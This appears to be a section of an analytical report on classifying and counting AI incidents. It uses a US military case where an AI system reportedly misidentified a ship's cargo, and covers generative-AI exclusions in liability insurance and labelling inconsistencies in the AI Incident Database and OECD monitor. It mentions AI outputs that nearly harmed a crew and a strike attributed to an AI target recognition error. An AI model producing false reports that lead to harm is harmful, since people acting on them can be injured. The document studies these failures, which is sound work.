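The AI Incident Database's *United States military* page lists the cargo case as Incident 1701, with a title that uses "Reportedly Misidentified" and not "hallucinated". The entry names the ship's crew and the Chinese government among those harmed or nearly harmed. Whether the case counts as near harm depends on what stopped the operation. Atherton and McGregor require an outside factor to have prevented the harm, so a robot that a worker unplugs counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down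 usually does not. They also define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and workflows, so if the late check was a routine part of the military's process for AI-assisted reports, one could argue that it was a built-in safeguard and the case doesn't qualify. However, the public account fits the database's near-harm classification better, because officials discovered the use of AI only by digging into the report.

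The cause does matter when editors link one failure to another. The guide defines a "variant" as a separate incident with the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. Editors could easily link a second false cargo report as a variant if the same chatbot had misread the same kind of table both times. But the guide recommends a looser "related incident" link when the system is unknown, as it is in the first case. A researcher who counts only variants could therefore miss the repeat.

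Severity and official responses also seem to depend little on the label. In their letter, as quoted by IANS, the senators requested the same investigation of the Minab strike and the cargo report, though they suggested a different cause for each. MIT's tracker scores incidents from the AI Incident Database for severity across ten categories of harm and lists possible causes separately. A language model classifies the incidents, and according to the site, some of its results will differ from the consensus of human experts.

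### What insurers exclude

A port operator or a company that screens cargo may buy commercial liability insurance, though a navy normally doesn't. Insurers have begun to exclude some harms involving AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording, which insurers can adopt. Its *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence. The form applies to policies for harm caused by a company's products or completed work.

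The form defines generative artificial intelligence as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. It doesn't mention hallucination, error or accuracy. If a chatbot's report leads a guard to injure a sailor, the exclusion could apply whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread the manifest or repeated a false one.

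The type of system matters more. A policyholder could argue that a classifier that returns only "weapons-related, 0.83" isn't generative because it doesn't write text. An insurer could reply that a score is a "response". If a safety officer writes "the scanner hallucinated", the insurer has a reason to treat the classifier as generative AI. Writing "false positive" instead would avoid that problem.

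Insurance Services Office also published two related forms. CG 40 48 excludes only "personal and advertising injury", a category that typically includes libel. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes CG 40 47, the broadest of the three, which also excludes bodily injury and property damage. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk based its definition on existing ones from government sources and the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

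The insurer Berkley goes further with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion, for policies that cover directors, professional errors and people who manage others' money. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion applies to the use or development of AI in general, so a policyholder probably couldn't avoid it by arguing that a classifier isn't generative. It also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that a third party produced with AI. A company that acted on a supplier's cargo report without knowing that a chatbot had written it could lose its cover.

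In July 2026, a Verisk vice president who had helped write the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Older policies may still cover AI failures because they don't explicitly exclude them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading court case yet showed how judges would interpret the new wording. The argument about classifiers is therefore untested.

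### Counts and trends

Inconsistent labels harm statistics more than they harm the handling of a single case. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. In one group of 19, which covers failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records, only four titles contain a form of the word "hallucination". At least six others describe quotations, references or cases as false, phantom, fictitious or nonexistent. Someone who searched the titles for "hallucination" to estimate how often AI systems invent sources would miss more cases than they found.

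The choice of what to collect has an even larger effect. The roundup contains unusually many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton became interested in election coverage there and worked backward through the local news. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. Charlotin's database of court decisions has a narrower subject and its own rules, and it adds more cases in a typical week than the 19 formal-record failures Atherton lists for three months.

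Inaccurate dates can also distort a trend. Under the guide, editors should use the date of the event if they can establish it, and the publication date of a report only as a last resort. The cargo incident happened in spring, according to its description, but the database dates it 18 September, when CNN published the story. The database probably uses that date because the exact day is not public, but a monthly chart would show the failure about half a year late.

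Machine-written labels are a further problem in the OECD's monitor. The summary for OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) attributes more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran to an AI "target recognition error", but the explanation of its classification discusses a contract for detecting underwater mines, finds no actual harm and calls the event a hazard. The monitor's separate March entry on the Minab strike also classified it as a hazard, so anyone counting entries could count the same strike as two hazards and no incidents.

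Articles about a single event can also receive different labels. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* groups four articles about the same uncrewed boats. The monitor labelled two articles as hazards and the other two as "complementary information", meaning background. None of these inconsistencies involves the word "hallucination", so banning the word wouldn't fix them.

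Even with perfect labels, AI incidents could appear to be rising or falling depending on what they are compared with. The OECD monitor holds about 17,600 incidents and hazards. According to its website, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This is useful for studying what journalists notice, but a near miss that a military keeps secret will not appear in the data.

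Near misses are especially hard to count. One classification on the AI Incident Database website lists 41 of 100 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. Depending on how many of the unclear cases caused harm, near misses could make up 15% to 59% of the total.

Better reporting forms would help in estimating the risk of a repeat. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes a shared format. According to an OECD summary, it has 29 criteria that countries can use while adapting their responses to their own laws. Separate fields for cause and harm would also let researchers compare invented cargoes with outdated records without guessing from titles.

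But no public database of failures can supply f, for the same reason that Charlotin's cannot give an error rate for court filings. If one of the cargo reports that analysts produced with AI in spring 2026 was false, the failure rate was 2% if they produced 50 and 0.02% if they produced 5,000. The command that issued the false report could count how many there were.
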